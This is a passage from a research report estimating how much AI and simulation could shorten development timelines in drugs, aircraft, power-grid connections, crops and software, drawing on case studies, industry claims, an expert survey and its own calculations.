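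*Diabetes Technology* reports that simulating a day takes less than two seconds. Even if that is the time for one patient, a developer could test a program on all 300 simulated patients for a day in under ten minutes. But the article warns that good results in the simulator don't guarantee good results in people. The simulator is mainly useful for ruling out poor programs and trying extreme situations, so developers still need human trials.

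The simulator also only had to replace an animal test, which is much easier than replacing a human trial. Animals respond to insulin differently from people, so a model based on human measurements could plausibly predict human results better than an animal test does.

### A simulated trial of breast scans

An in-silico trial uses simulated patients or devices instead of real ones. FDA scientists ran one called VICTRE to compare mammography, which produces a flat X-ray image of the breast, with tomosynthesis, which combines several X-rays into a three-dimensional image.

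In *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography*, Badano, Graff and colleagues (2018) generated 2,986 virtual patients, added lesions to some of them and simulated the path of the X-rays. A program then looked for the lesions and detected them better with tomosynthesis than with digital mammography, for every breast size and type of lesion. According to *In silico imaging clinical trials*, this agreed with an earlier human trial in which more than 400 women had both kinds of scan.

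The program had an easier task than the radiologists in the human trial, because the researchers gave it each lesion's shape and possible location in advance. The researchers could also compare their results with a trial that had already finished. Agreement with a known result is weaker evidence than a correct forecast, because people may keep refining a model until it matches.

VICTRE also addressed a narrower question than the one doctors and patients care about. Simulating X-rays can show whether a tumour will be visible, but not whether finding it earlier will save the patient's life. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices*, published in 2024, describes a trial of the two methods in more than 100,000 patients, which was still under way at the time.

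### Boeing's wind-tunnel tests

Aircraft designers test model wings in wind tunnels, but they can also calculate the airflow using computational fluid dynamics (CFD). A chart in *Contributions of CFD to the 787* (Ball, 2008) shows that Boeing tested 77 wings for the 767, which it designed around 1980, and 11 for the 787.

Boeing's other figures differ. In Boeing (2003), a company executive said "more than 50" wings for the 767 and expected no more than a dozen for the 787. In the Council on Competitiveness' *Boeing Catches a Lift with High Performance Computing* (2009), Ball, a Boeing engineer, said seven for recent models. The number of wings therefore fell by somewhere between three-quarters and nine-tenths.

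Wind-tunnel testing as a whole fell by only about half, according to Ball. Boeing still used wind tunnels alongside calculation to study flight at low speeds, when the flaps are out and the airflow is more complicated. It was still checking its computer programs for take-off and landing in 2011, according to OLCF's *HPC keeps American aerospace competitive* (2011). Flutter, a dangerous vibration that airflow can cause in a wing, was even harder to simulate. Ball (2009) lists very limited test data and few validated methods among the obstacles.

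Fewer wing tests did not make the whole programme faster. The 787 took two years longer than the 777 to get from launch to first flight, mostly because of problems elsewhere in the programme. Boeing also used its extra computing power to study more conditions. Its engineers could calculate only six or seven combinations of forces for the 707 in the 1950s, but thousands by 2009. The extra calculations may have improved the wings without making them ready sooner.

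Ball ended a 2008 talk by asking when simulation would replace demonstration as the way to certify an aircraft. Eighteen years later, Boeing was still flying the 777-9 in Iceland to test it in crosswinds.

### The T-7A trainer

The T-7A is a training jet that Boeing and the Swedish company Saab designed for the US Air Force. It is the first Air Force aircraft "designed and built using all-digital methods", according to *Advanced T-7A Red Hawk jet trainer cleared for production* (Daigle, 2026). Boeing advertised these methods as a way to achieve "more rapid, affordable future aircraft development" (NTSA, 2023).

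The methods seem to have worked well in the factory. Suppliers could drill holes so precisely that workers did not have to redrill them during assembly. This cut assembly hours by 80% on the test aircraft, according to Boeing's figures in GAO's *Advanced Pilot Trainer* (2023).

Work on the escape system went much worse. An explosive cord breaks the canopy before small rockets push the pilot's seat out of the aircraft. Engineers tested this by firing a cockpit along rails with a dummy inside. In tests before February 2023, the blast pressure was high enough to cause concussion in more than 20% of escapes, while the Air Force's limit was 5%. Officials told GAO that there was little test data on brain injuries from blasts in enclosed spaces, and few methods for predicting them. It took more than 15 months to analyse one test, agree on changes and run the next, partly because Boeing and the Air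 Force disagreed about how to apply the injury standards.

The aircraft also has to manoeuvre with its wings at 25 degrees to the oncoming air. In flight tests at high angles, unexpected airflow made the wings move in ways the pilot had not commanded. A programme engineer told GAO that neither wind tunnels nor computer models predict this kind of flight well. Other engineers expected to fix the problem with software instead of redesigning the aircraft.

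In 2018 the Air Force planned to approve production in December 2023, but it did not do so until April 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines* (2026). The aircraft could enter service in 2027 (Seck, *Too easy to fly?*, 2026), about a year later than planned in 2018. In its 2026 assessment, GAO expects most development tests to finish by April 2028 and the rest by May 2029. It blames the delays on extra engineering analysis, slow software work, and a lack of spare parts and maintenance staff that kept aircraft on the ground.

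Boeing owned and flew early T-7A prototypes, but the Air Force can't use the results as formal test data because the prototypes differ too much from the later test aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *T-7A test delays continue, production decision imminent*.

Not all of the T-7A's delays and problems can be blamed on simulation. The Air Force awarded the contract in 2018, but people who call the aircraft ten years late, as many do, are counting from a 2010 estimate. Breaking Defense (2026) traces many of the later problems to the contract's fixed price, which led to disputes over what Boeing had to provide.

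In 2023 Frank Kendall, then Air Force Secretary, called the promise of digital design "over-hyped" and said it would never replace testing (Defense One, 2023). The T-7A supports his criticism of the hype, but it can't show that simulation will never replace testing. GAO reports that the programme has no plans for a digital twin, a model of a particular aircraft that engineers update with measurements from it.

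### Digital twins of patients

In drug trials, "digital twin" often just means a forecast of how a particular patient would do without the new drug. The American company Unlearn trains an AI model on data from patients in earlier trials, then uses each new patient's first measurements to make the forecast. Statisticians adjust for these forecasts when comparing treated patients with the control group, which removes some of the variation between patients.

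If the forecasts have a correlation of r with the actual results, they remove a share r² of the variance, which is 25% at a correlation of 0.5. A trial that needed 500 patients on the drug and 500 on a placebo could then reach the same precision with only 300 on the placebo. Recruiting 20% fewer patients at the same rate would cut the typical 16.3 months of enrolment by about three months, but would not shorten the follow-up.

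In September 2022, the European Medicines Agency accepted Unlearn's forecast-based statistical method for phase 2 and 3 trials whose results are measured on a continuous scale. FDA guidance from 2023 also allows companies to adjust for patients' characteristics at the start of a trial. Both approaches keep a randomly chosen control group. If the forecasts are poor, they add little precision, but the comparison stays fair because both groups get forecasts from the same model.

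Replacing the control group entirely would be riskier. For example, a model trained on older records might predict that 30% of patients will die within a year, when better care has since reduced this to 25%. A useless drug would then appear to save five patients in every hundred. Regulators sometimes accept a comparison with past patients, mainly for rare or deadly diseases where a control group is impractical or unethical.

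### Animal tests and whole-cell models

In December 2022, Congress removed the legal requirement to test new drugs on animals, although the FDA can still ask for such tests. In April 2025, the FDA published a plan to make animal studies the exception within three to five years. The FDA started with monoclonal antibodies, which often act on human proteins that animals lack or have in a different form. In December 2025, it proposed dropping or shortening six-month monkey studies for some of these drugs.

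The plan relies on lab-grown human cells as well as computer models. Dropping a six-month monkey study may save much less than six months, or no time at all, because companies usually run their longest animal studies during the early human trials.

A complete simulation of a human cell might replace many more tests, but the most complete models so far are of bacteria. In 2012, Jonathan Karr and colleagues published a model of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, which has 525 genes. The model used more than 1,900 measured values from over 900 publications, and it predicted with 79% accuracy whether the bacterium needed a particular gene to survive. By 2025, researchers at the University of Illinois had simulated the full life cycle of a bacterium with 493 genes in three dimensions. A human cell has about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, and its behaviour also depends on the cells around it.

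Other researchers train AI models on measurements of cells without writing down the equations. In 2025, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested how well several such models predict the effects of changing a gene's activity. None did better than simple statistical methods. Newer models may do better, but a company would need a similar comparison before relying on them.

### When a simulation can replace a test

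These examples suggest that simulation can replace a physical test when engineers know the governing equations and can solve them accurately enough, or when past measurements cover the case.

| Case | Equations | Relevant measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin control | Partly known | Many, from patients | Replaced animal tests |
| Breast scans | Known for X-rays | Many | Agreed with a human trial |
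| 787 wing design | Known, approximate solutions work | Many, from earlier wings | Far fewer wings tested |
| Flutter | Known, hard to solve | Few | Tests still needed |
| T-7A at high angles | Known, hard to solve | Few | Unexpected wing movements |
| T-7A ejection injuries | Largely unknown | Few | Early tests failed |
| New drug in patients | Largely unknown | Some, for similar drugs | Trials still needed |

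Engineers have had the equations of airflow since the 19th century, but turbulent air contains eddies too small and numerous to calculate around a whole aircraft, so programs approximate their effect. Faster computers and better methods could extend simulation to more problems like this, where the equations are known but too hard to solve in full. A science-only AI would probably help most with these problems, because they mainly require better calculation. It would help less with ejection injuries, where researchers also lack measurements.

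It is easier to tell after a test than before it whether existing measurements cover a new design. Boeing had decades of experience with wings when it designed the 787, but its engineers only discovered a weakness where the wings join the body during a ground test. That experience was less relevant than it may have seemed because the 787 had a composite structure. Designers who overestimate how much their measurements cover may skip a test they need.

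### Why simulators need physical data

The diabetes simulator has needed new measurements each time researchers extended its use. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* reports that the 2008 and 2013 versions gave the same glucose curve for the same meal at breakfast and dinner, although real patients' response to insulin changes during the day. Researchers corrected this in the 2017 version, using meals with chemical tracers that let them follow the glucose through the body. *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* describes how they needed data from patients who had taken repeated doses to add insulin degludec, a long-acting insulin.

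Researchers also need physical tests to find out how often a simulator fails. Showing with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 1% of cases requires about 300 randomly chosen cases with no failures. Companies that build and test prototypes collect some of this data from the ones that fail, but a drug company can't run 300 large trials to check a model.

This makes a simulator more useful for the tenth similar product than for the first. Suppose a simulator takes three years to build and check, and then saves a year on each product. A company that waited for the simulator would launch its first product two years later than if it had used ordinary tests. An AI could write the program in days and choose the most informative measurements, but if two of the three years were needed to follow patients, the first product would still be a year late.

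## Measured effects of AI on work after the design

Better simulations would replace some physical tests, but much of the time after the design is spent on paperwork, routine laboratory work and dealing with people. Companies already use AI for some of this work, so there is some evidence of how much time it saves, though much of it comes from the companies themselves.

### Three kinds of later work

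Technical desk work is calculation and writing that someone could do at a computer. Technical physical work needs instruments, materials or machines. Work with people depends on what other people know, want or decide. The table gives examples from each industry.

| Industry | Technical desk work | Technical physical work | Work with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Trial statistics, approval dossiers | Blood tests, storage tests | Recruitment, consent |
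| Power plants | Grid studies | Wildlife surveys, equipment inspection | Land deals, permit decisions |
| Aircraft | Load calculations | Flight tests | Agreeing on tests with the regulator |
| Crops | Safety dossiers | Field trials | Import approval |
| Process plants | Process models | Pilot runs | Loans |
| Chips | Tracing defects in factory data | Test wafers | Agreements with suppliers |
| Software | Code migration | Almost none | Getting users to switch |

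A science-only AI could do most of the desk work and help plan the physical work, but it could do little of the work with people.

Some tasks are hard to classify because they combine calculation with judgment about people. To choose hospitals for a drug trial, a company can estimate from medical records how many suitable patients each one sees, but it also has to guess whether the doctors will find time to recruit them. A science-only AI could use each hospital's past enrolment figures, but it would probably miss that the doctor responsible for a good record was about to retire.

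Approval also combines desk work, such as checking the numbers in a dossier, with other work, such as deciding how much risk patients should accept. In a grid study, dividing the cost of a new power line among several projects becomes a calculation once everyone has accepted the rules.

### Time saved in clinical trials

In August 2026, the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, an academic research group, estimated how much an AI agent would help a cancer drug programme. The agent comes from Medable, which sells software for running trials. It helps staff monitor trials by reviewing incoming data, requesting missing values from hospitals and drafting emails. The staff check most of its work.

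Medable's *New Tufts CSDD Analysis Finds AI Agents Can Deliver* (2026) reports a saving of 18 weeks from using AI in clinical trials, but Axios' *AI brings savings to clinical trials* and the trade magazine GEN report about 10. GEN and Medable agree on the two main parts of the saving, which are 109 to 119 days in enrolment and about two weeks in closing the database at the end. Together these come to 17.6 to 19 weeks, so 18 is probably the intended figure. A typical drug spends ten years in clinical development, of which 18 weeks is 3.5% and 10 weeks is 2%.

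The result comes from a model, not from a comparison of trials with and without the agent. Medable supplied the time savings and the agent's cost, and Tufts combined them with its own data on cancer trials. Medable's chief medical officer told PharmaVoice, another trade publication, that she expected similar savings for other diseases but had no data on them.

Nearly nine-tenths of the modelled time saving comes from faster enrolment, but Medable's announcement doesn't explain how better monitoring brings in patients sooner. Perhaps staff who spend less time checking data can give hospitals more help with recruiting. A science-only AI that did nothing but check the data might save just the two weeks at the end.

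The cost savings are easier to believe. Tufts estimates that a company would spend $4.4 million less on monitoring visits in a phase 2 trial and $5.6 million less in phase 3. The agent would also free staff time worth $600,000 in phase 2 and $1.7 million in phase 3. The company could use that time on other trials, but freeing it would not shorten the first trial.

The British drug company GSK aims to make all its trials 15% faster with a mix of AI and other digital tools, according to Aaj TV's *Drugmakers turn to AI to speed trials, regulatory submissions* (2026). If its trials take up about seven of the ten clinical years, that would save roughly one year per drug. GSK says the tools helped it save about £8 million on late-stage trials of an asthma drug, but that figure doesn't show whether the trials finished earlier.

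Novartis, a Swiss drug maker, says it used AI to choose hospitals for a 14,000-person heart trial in a two-hour meeting, instead of the usual four to six weeks. A company can't sign contracts with hospitals before it has chosen them, so the faster choice probably moved the whole trial forward. Even so, the weeks saved are a small part of a trial that lasts for years.

The largest claim comes from Formation Bio, which buys promising drugs and runs the trials itself. It says AI can save up to half the time of a trial by speeding up recruitment, regulatory filings and analysis (Perrigo, 2026, *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials*). The company doesn't use AI to shorten the treatment itself, so the claim is less plausible when treatment is long. If a trial takes 16 months to recruit its patients, another 12 to finish treating the last one, and six for preparation and analysis, the company would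 have to do 22 months of other work in five to halve the total of 34. The claim is more plausible for a drug that patients take for only a month, because the company would then have to cut the other work by only about half.

### Success rates of AI-enabled drugs

AI used during design can also affect later stages. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) compares drugs that small companies developed with AI with drugs that similar companies developed without it. In the latest three years, 75% of the AI-enabled drugs succeeded in phase 1, well above the rate for the others. The two groups did about equally well in phase 2, and too few AI-enabled drugs had completed phase 3 for a comparison.

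Most of these companies used AI to design molecules for targets that researchers already knew. Better molecules would help most with the safety and dosing tests of phase 1. In phase 2, even an excellent molecule will fail if the target is wrong.

The sample is small, and companies built around AI may differ from others in ways unrelated to AI. They might also be more willing to move a doubtful drug into phase 2 to impress investors. Roland's phase 2 result is some evidence against that, because doubtful drugs would probably have lowered the success rate.

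The higher phase 1 pass rate would save more money than time. By Sertkaya and Berger's figures, about 60% of drugs pass phase 1, and eight enter it for each one that reaches the market. If 75% passed, only 6.4 would need to enter, but each successful drug would spend as long in trials as before.

Across the industry, success rates did not change in 2025, and development took as long as at any point in the past decade. Total development time is a poor test of AI, because drugs that finished in 2025 had spent most of their ten years in trials before the current tools existed. The longer enrolment times and longer gaps between trials in 2025 are better evidence that AI has not yet sped up the industry, although the shift towards cancer trials may hide a small gain. In January 2026, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen said investors might have to wait another one to three years to measure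 the effect, Aaj TV reports.

### From a new target to phase 3

Rentosertib is one of the best-documented drugs discovered with AI. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. The company's software ranked possible targets using gene data from patients, published research and other sources, and put a protein called TNIK first. Another program then proposed molecules to block it.

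*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) reports that going from finding the target to choosing a candidate for preclinical development took roughly 18 months, including laboratory work. The first molecules blocked TNIK well, but they dissolved poorly and liver enzymes broke them down too quickly, so the researchers had to improve and retest them.

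Insilico Medicine (2026) says its programmes take an average of 12 to 18 months to reach this point, compared with the usual 2.5 to 4 years. It has chosen 31 candidates, so rentosertib's speed was probably not just luck. But the company has an interest in the comparison, and its programmes may have been easier than average. A TD Cowen survey of 80 industry leaders and insiders reported that AI cut preclinical time and costs by as much as 70%, according to Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development*. That figure is the best case, and the typical saving may be much smaller.

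The later stages are taking much longer. In a phase 2 trial, 71 patients took rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. On average, patients who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The four groups had about 18 patients each, so this difference could easily shrink in a larger trial.

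Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that the first phase 3 patient received the drug in September 2026. The company plans to enrol 320 patients and treat them for 52 weeks. The lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of phase 3, in 2029 or 2030, if all goes well. On that schedule, approval would come more than five years after Ren and colleagues published the phase 1 results in March 2024. That is over three times as long as it took to find the target and the molecule.

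### Grid connection studies

Software has also sped up grid studies, and the old and new methods can be compared on the same task. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, uses a program called SUGAR. The program simulates the network, chooses upgrades by fixed rules, and repeats the calculation until no lines are overloaded. Because engineers wrote the rules and the program needs no model of people, its results are a good guide to what a science-only AI could do in grid studies.

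*Accelerating the Interconnection Process with Advanced Software and Automation* (Westphal, 2025), a presentation by a MISO manager, reports a test of the SUGAR software on a study that MISO had already completed. SUGAR found more than 99% of the constraints that MISO's existing software had identified, and it finished in days work that had taken months.

David Rosner, a member of FERC, urged grid operators to adopt such software in March 2025, according to T&D World's *FERC Commissioner Rosner Urges ISOs and RTOs to Advance Interconnection Automation* (2025). *Commissioner Rosner's Letters to ISOs/RTOs Regarding Interconnection Automation* cites an even larger gain, from a program that took ten days to reproduce a study that had taken nearly two years, with largely similar results. That comparison probably overstates the time saved, because the two years may have included correcting data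 and waiting for developers, and a program that repeats a finished study can skip most of that.

MISO's schedule allows about 373 days from the start of the first study to a signed agreement. The three study phases take 100, 105 and 60 of those days, and negotiating the agreement takes the other 108. Reducing the first phase to ten days would shorten the schedule to 283 days, making it 1.3 times as fast.

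In practice, each group of projects takes three to four years, partly because when projects withdraw late, the resulting restudies delay later groups. Saving 90 days would shorten a 3.5-year wait by only 7%. RTO Insider's *Suite of Unified Grid Analyses with Renewables (SUGAR)* reports that the groups from 2022 and 2023 fell behind schedule again while MISO was introducing the automated process. Those groups might have been even later without automation, but so far MISO has shown only that one kind of study got faster.

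Faster restudies could matter more, because a late withdrawal would do less harm to the other projects if engineers could repeat a study in days. Rosner says that software companies already report large savings on restudies. Even then, many projects would have to wait after signing. In October 2025, 404 projects totaling 59 gigawatts had agreements with MISO but were not yet running.

Another software company, Nira Energy, claims that its program lets eight planners do the work of 80, according to pv magazine's *Speeding interconnection through automation is a proven technology says software executive* (2025). Its co-founder also says that many planners spend 80% to 90% of their time handling data files. Eliminating that work would make them five to ten times as productive, reaching the claimed tenfold gain only at 90%. A grid operator could use the gain to finish its studies sooner or to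 employ fewer planners, but only faster studies would help the developers waiting for them.

### Permits and robotic laboratories

In an environmental review, AI could draft the chapters and check that they agree with one another, but ecologists would still have to survey birds in the breeding season, and the agency would still have to let the public comment. Suppose a two-year review includes six months of writing, and AI cuts that to one month. The decision would come five months sooner if everyone else was waiting for the text, but no sooner if the writers had to wait for the bird survey anyway. Writers would save the same number of hours in both cases, so a fair test would compare the start and end dates of similar reviews with and without AI.

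Robotic laboratories speed up physical work partly because they can run 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as a person on a 40-hour week. In 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their robotic A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and argued that none of the materials was new. The robots had mixed and heated the samples quickly, but identifying the products was harder.

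A robot also can't speed up the process it is running. It can load a furnace at midnight, but a sample that needs eight hours of heating will still take that long. It would save almost no time on a six-month test of how a drug keeps in storage.

### Shorter or only cheaper

The best evidence that AI shortens calendar time comes from early drug discovery. Later steps can't begin until there is a drug candidate, so most of the year or more that Insilico says it saves should come off the total time. Novartis's hospital selection may also have taken weeks off the total. Grid studies have become faster, but the wait for a connection hasn't yet become shorter. Similarly, AI has sped up coding more than software releases.

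The evidence that AI lowers the cost of trial monitoring is stronger than the evidence that it helps trials finish earlier. The evidence on preparing documents for regulators falls somewhere in between. A company can't apply for approval until its final trial report is ready, so faster drafting at that stage would bring the application forward. ITM, a German drug company, told Reuters that AI could save weeks by converting trial reports into the FDA's format, but the company had not yet used AI this way.

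Lower costs can still save time if a company spends the savings on a faster trial. If 20 hospitals take 15 months to recruit the patients for a trial, 30 hospitals that each recruit at the same rate would take 10 months. Savings of $5.6 million might pay for some of the extra hospitals. But the company would have to choose a faster trial over a cheaper one, and the new hospitals would need enough suitable patients of their own.

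## How much a science-only AI could shorten: expert estimates and a calculation

In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how much AI could speed up a research project, from first idea to published paper.

### Nine research tasks

They divide a project into nine tasks: reviewing the literature, forming a hypothesis, designing experiments, getting ethics approval, running the experiments, analysing the data, interpreting the results, writing the paper and publishing it. They class running the experiments as physical work and the other eight as cognitive.

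Hebenstreit and colleagues reviewed the literature up to March 2025 and obtained 20 estimates of how much AI or automation speeds up a task. People who used AI for consulting, writing or coding worked 1.3 to 2.2 times as fast, while some fully automated systems were more than 100 times as fast as people. The researchers concluded that the AI of the time could roughly double the speed of physical and cognitive tasks. They thought a future AI that needed almost no supervision might do physical tasks up to 25 times as fast and cognitive tasks up to 100 times as fast.

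The larger speed-up estimates are less well supported than the smaller ones. In one protein-engineering project, automation cut the work from 6–12 months to six months. The researchers thought better planning could reduce this to two months, and continuous operation to one or two weeks. The review counts all three as separate estimates, so its highest figure (15 to 50 times) is a projection, not a speed-up the project achieved. Another estimate comes from a robot chemist that ran 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times as fast as manual work. It handled 16 samples in parallel, which helps much less when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

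To estimate the effect on a whole project, Hebenstreit and colleagues divide the time that AI can compress by the speed-up, then add the fixed time for biological processes. Their example is a three-year project with 24 months of cognitive work, nine of laboratory work and three of biological waiting, such as for cells to grow. Doubling the speed of the first two shortens the project to 12 + 4.5 + 3 = 19.5 months, which is 1.8 times as fast. The maximum gains shorten it to 3.6 months, including the three months of biological waiting, which is ten times as fast.

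They left out simulation as a replacement for experiments because its effects are hard to predict. This omission matters most at the high end. If simulation halved the time spent waiting on biological processes, the project would take 2.1 months and be 17 times as fast.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) also arrives at a tenfold gain, which it treats as consistent with Amodei's forecast for biology. It assumes that about 90% of scientific labour is routine, so research would go ten times as fast only if the routine work took no time. If AI did that work ten times as fast, which the paper calls plausible, research as a whole would go only 5.3 times as fast.

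### What eight researchers thought

Hebenstreit and colleagues then asked eight senior biomedical researchers about projects they had led. The projects took 72 months on average, including 20 months for experiments, 14 for getting the paper published and 12 for data analysis.

The researchers doubted the maximum gains for the central parts of their work. All seven who answered thought a 100-fold speed-up was too high for designing experiments. Seven of eight said the same about forming hypotheses, and seven of eight thought a 25-fold speed-up was too high for running experiments. They found large gains more plausible for data analysis, ethics approval and writing. They had seen the published speed-ups before answering, which may have biased their judgments upwards.

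They also rated 12 possible limits on the gains. Scoring their answers from 1 (insignificant) to 5 (crucial) and averaging them gives this ranking:

| Limit | Average score |
|---|---|
| Scientists' ability to absorb the change | 4.0 |
| Biological and physical time; quality of data; adaptation of institutions | 3.5 each |
| Checking results by experiment; human accountability | 3.4 each |
| Ethical judgment; coordination; safety and security | 3.3 each |
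| Resources and infrastructure | 3.1 |
| Handling large volumes of data | 2.8 |
| Human strategic direction | 2.6 |

With only eight people giving ratings, just the top and bottom of the list mean much. The top item was the only one that everybody rated as at least a moderate limit. Ratings of biological time ranged from insignificant to crucial, presumably because the projects differed. One researcher had needed blood samples from 200 people, and another had measured an effect three months after treatment. A third had spent 12 months on experiments that tried to optimise the wrong thing, and wasn't sure that an AI with human-level judgment would have avoided the mistake.

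The survey also gives a rough limit on how much time a science-only AI could save. If it did all the literature, design, analysis and writing work instantly, but experiments, ethics approval and publication took as long as they do now, the average project would still take 36 months, half as long as now. A new drug would then still need human trials.

### Newer estimates for drugs

Drug companies' recent estimates mostly concern the years before human trials. *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Ya Libnan, draws on interviews with scientists at several large companies. Novartis said the average time from starting a project to choosing a drug candidate had fallen from three years to between 18 months and two years. Novo Nordisk said it now needs about three rounds of designing and testing molecules instead of eight, and that each round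 takes four weeks instead of eight. The total therefore falls from 64 weeks to about 12, a year less. Sanofi's head of AI strategy for research expects AI to cut early discovery times by 20% to 25% within two years, and perhaps by half within five.

PharmaVoice quotes an estimate that AI could shorten drug development by six to 18 months. For a drug that takes 117 months to develop, that would make development 1.05 to 1.18 times as fast. Waqas Haque, a cancer doctor who helped to count the AI-enabled drugs in trials, told Reuters he didn't expect regulators to approve them any sooner.

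Faster discovery could slow trials down. Jean-Philippe Vert, who runs the AI company Bioptimus, warns in Technology Networks' *AI Is Accelerating Drug Discovery, but Patients Will Prove Its True Value* that too many drug candidates will enter trials, where companies already struggle to find patients. If competition for patients lengthened recruitment by 10%, three trials that each now take 16.3 months to enrol would need about five more months in total.

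### Three cases for a drug

The calculation below is this report's own. It uses the stage times from earlier sections, and several assumptions where nobody has measured the time. In case A, design takes no time. In case B, technical desk work after the design is also ten times as fast. In case C, the number of failed rounds also halves, and simulation replaces tests where there is evidence that it can. In all three cases, decisions by other people, construction and most physical work take as long as they do now.

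For a drug, the starting point is Sertkaya and Berger's 117.1 months, of which 31.2 come before human trials.

| | Cautious | Generous |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 117.1 months | 117.1 months |
| A: saved before human trials | 19.2 | 31.2 |
| Time left | 97.9 (1.20 times as fast) | 85.9 (1.36) |
| B: saved on later desk work | 3.6 | 9.0 |
| Time left | 94.3 (1.24) | 76.9 (1.52) |
| C: saved by simulation and fewer failures | 3.0 | 15.0 |
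| Time left | 91.3 (1.28) | 61.9 (1.89) |

The generous version of case A removes all the time before human trials, while the cautious version leaves 12 months for animal tests and other laboratory work.

Case B assumes that the company and the FDA spend between four and ten months on desk work that holds everything else up, such as writing trial plans, analysing results and preparing the application. Some of the 16.2 months of FDA review also counts, because Sertkaya and Berger include the time the company takes to answer the agency's questions. The savings that companies report so far are closer to the cautious figure. *AI Reshapes Drug Development Workflows, But Breakthrough Molecules Still Elusive* (Farhat, 2026) describes AI saving weeks on finding trial sites and participants and on drafting regulatory documents, though finding sites and participants partly depends on people.

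In case C, forecasts of how patients would do without the drug save three months of recruitment, as they might in a suitable trial. The generous version saves another 12 months because simulation makes one trial unnecessary. Sanofi told Reuters that it saved at least a year on an asthma drug by using AI to skip a dose-finding study. This is one company's account of one drug, so such a large saving may be unusual. Halving the number of failures saves no time here, because the 117 months are for a drug that passed every stage.

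### The same cases in other industries

Each case in the table includes the savings from the cases before it.

| Project and case | Cautious assumption | Generous assumption | Times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grid-connected plant** (55 months) | | | |
| A | Equipment is already designed | The same | 1.0 |
| B | One study finishes 3 months sooner | All 20 months of studies take 2 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
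| C | Half of 6 months of restudies disappear | Half of the remaining 2 months disappear | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| **Airliner** (8.7 years) | | | |
| A | Only the 1.2 years of concept work disappear | Design disappears, but preparing factories takes 1.6 years | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| B | 0.2 years of desk work during certification | 0.5 years of desk work | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| C | Half of 0.5 years lost to design faults | Half of 2 years lost to design faults | 1.2 to 2.0 |
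| **Crop trait** (16.5 years) | | | |
| A | Only the 2.1 years of early discovery disappear | All 6 years before breeding disappear | 1.1 to 1.6 |
| B | 3 months of dossier work | 1 year of dossier work | 1.2 to 1.7 |
| C | Simulation replaces no tests | Simulation replaces one field season | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| **Software migration** | | | |
| A | New version is already designed | The same | 1.0 |
| B | IPv6, where networks wait for one another | Bun, with a year of translation and 14 weeks to release | 1.0 to 3.4 |
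| C | IPv6, as before | Half of Bun's 14 weeks also disappear | 1.0 to 5.4 |

The grid figures hardly change between cases B and C, because most of the time comes after the engineering studies. For the airliner, the main uncertainty is how quickly Boeing and its suppliers could have prepared their factories if they had received a finished design on the first day. Case C still includes all the flight tests, because regulators require them.

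For crops, a better way of choosing seedlings would save little time. The 2022 survey suggests that breeding could finish about four years before the last import approval, so saving two generations of plants would only lengthen the wait for regulators. But saving a field season before the company applies for approval would bring the launch forward.

Software has the widest range because ownership and compatibility vary widely. Bun's actual gain was 4.2 times, more than case B allows, because Claude did the translation 33 times as fast. Research may vary in the same way. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that how much AI speeds up each discipline will depend on how well people remove the bottlenecks in checking results.

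### Which inputs matter most

The table shows how the speed-up from instant drug design changes when one input changes.

| Changed input | Times as fast in case A |
|---|---|
| None | 1.36 |
| The clock starts at the first human trial | 1.00 |
| The clock starts 5.5 years before human trials | 1.77 |
| The clock stops three years after approval | 1.26 |
| Trials and review take ten years instead of 7.2 | 1.26 |
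| Companies try one candidate at a time | 2.12 |

The last row is so different because it counts the failures. Only 8.5% of candidates reach the market, so there are almost 11 failures for each success on average. If each attempt began only after the previous one had failed, and failed drugs spent the usual time in each step, the wait would be about 58 years. Instant design would cut it to 27 years, and also halving the number of failures would cut it to 17, a 3.4-fold speed-up. But companies develop many candidates at once, so for most diseases the gain is probably much closer to the one in the first row.

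Nobody knows whether AI will halve the failures. According to Axios, the FDA had not approved any drug discovered by AI as of July 2026, and sceptics think the failure rate could stay around 90% because the models don't account well enough for how people differ.

The AI's speed at desk work matters much less. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), climate scientists used AI to help write a scientific assessment that they thought would otherwise have taken 100 to more than 200 hours. 54% of them estimated that AI had made the work two to three times as fast, and 31% estimated more than ten times. If the desk work in the generous case B were three times as fast instead of ten, the drug would arrive 1.48 times as fast instead of 1.52 times. It is therefore more useful to measure how much desk work is on the critical path than how fast the AI does it.

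### If people changed the rules or paid for overlap

The same AI would save a larger share of the time if people shortened the other stages. Suppose companies overlapped their trials enough to cut the time from the start of phase 1 to the start of FDA review by a third, from 70 months to 46. Suppose the FDA also reviewed each drug 4.5 months faster, about what a priority voucher saved for Hernexeos. These changes alone would make drug development 1.31 times as fast, about the same speedup as instant design alone. Combined with instant design, they would make it twice as fast, taking 58 months instead of 117.

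The Moderna vaccine was exceptional in needing only nine months for trials and review. If every drug needed only that long, eliminating the 31.2 months before trials would make development 4.5 times as fast, instead of 1.36 times.

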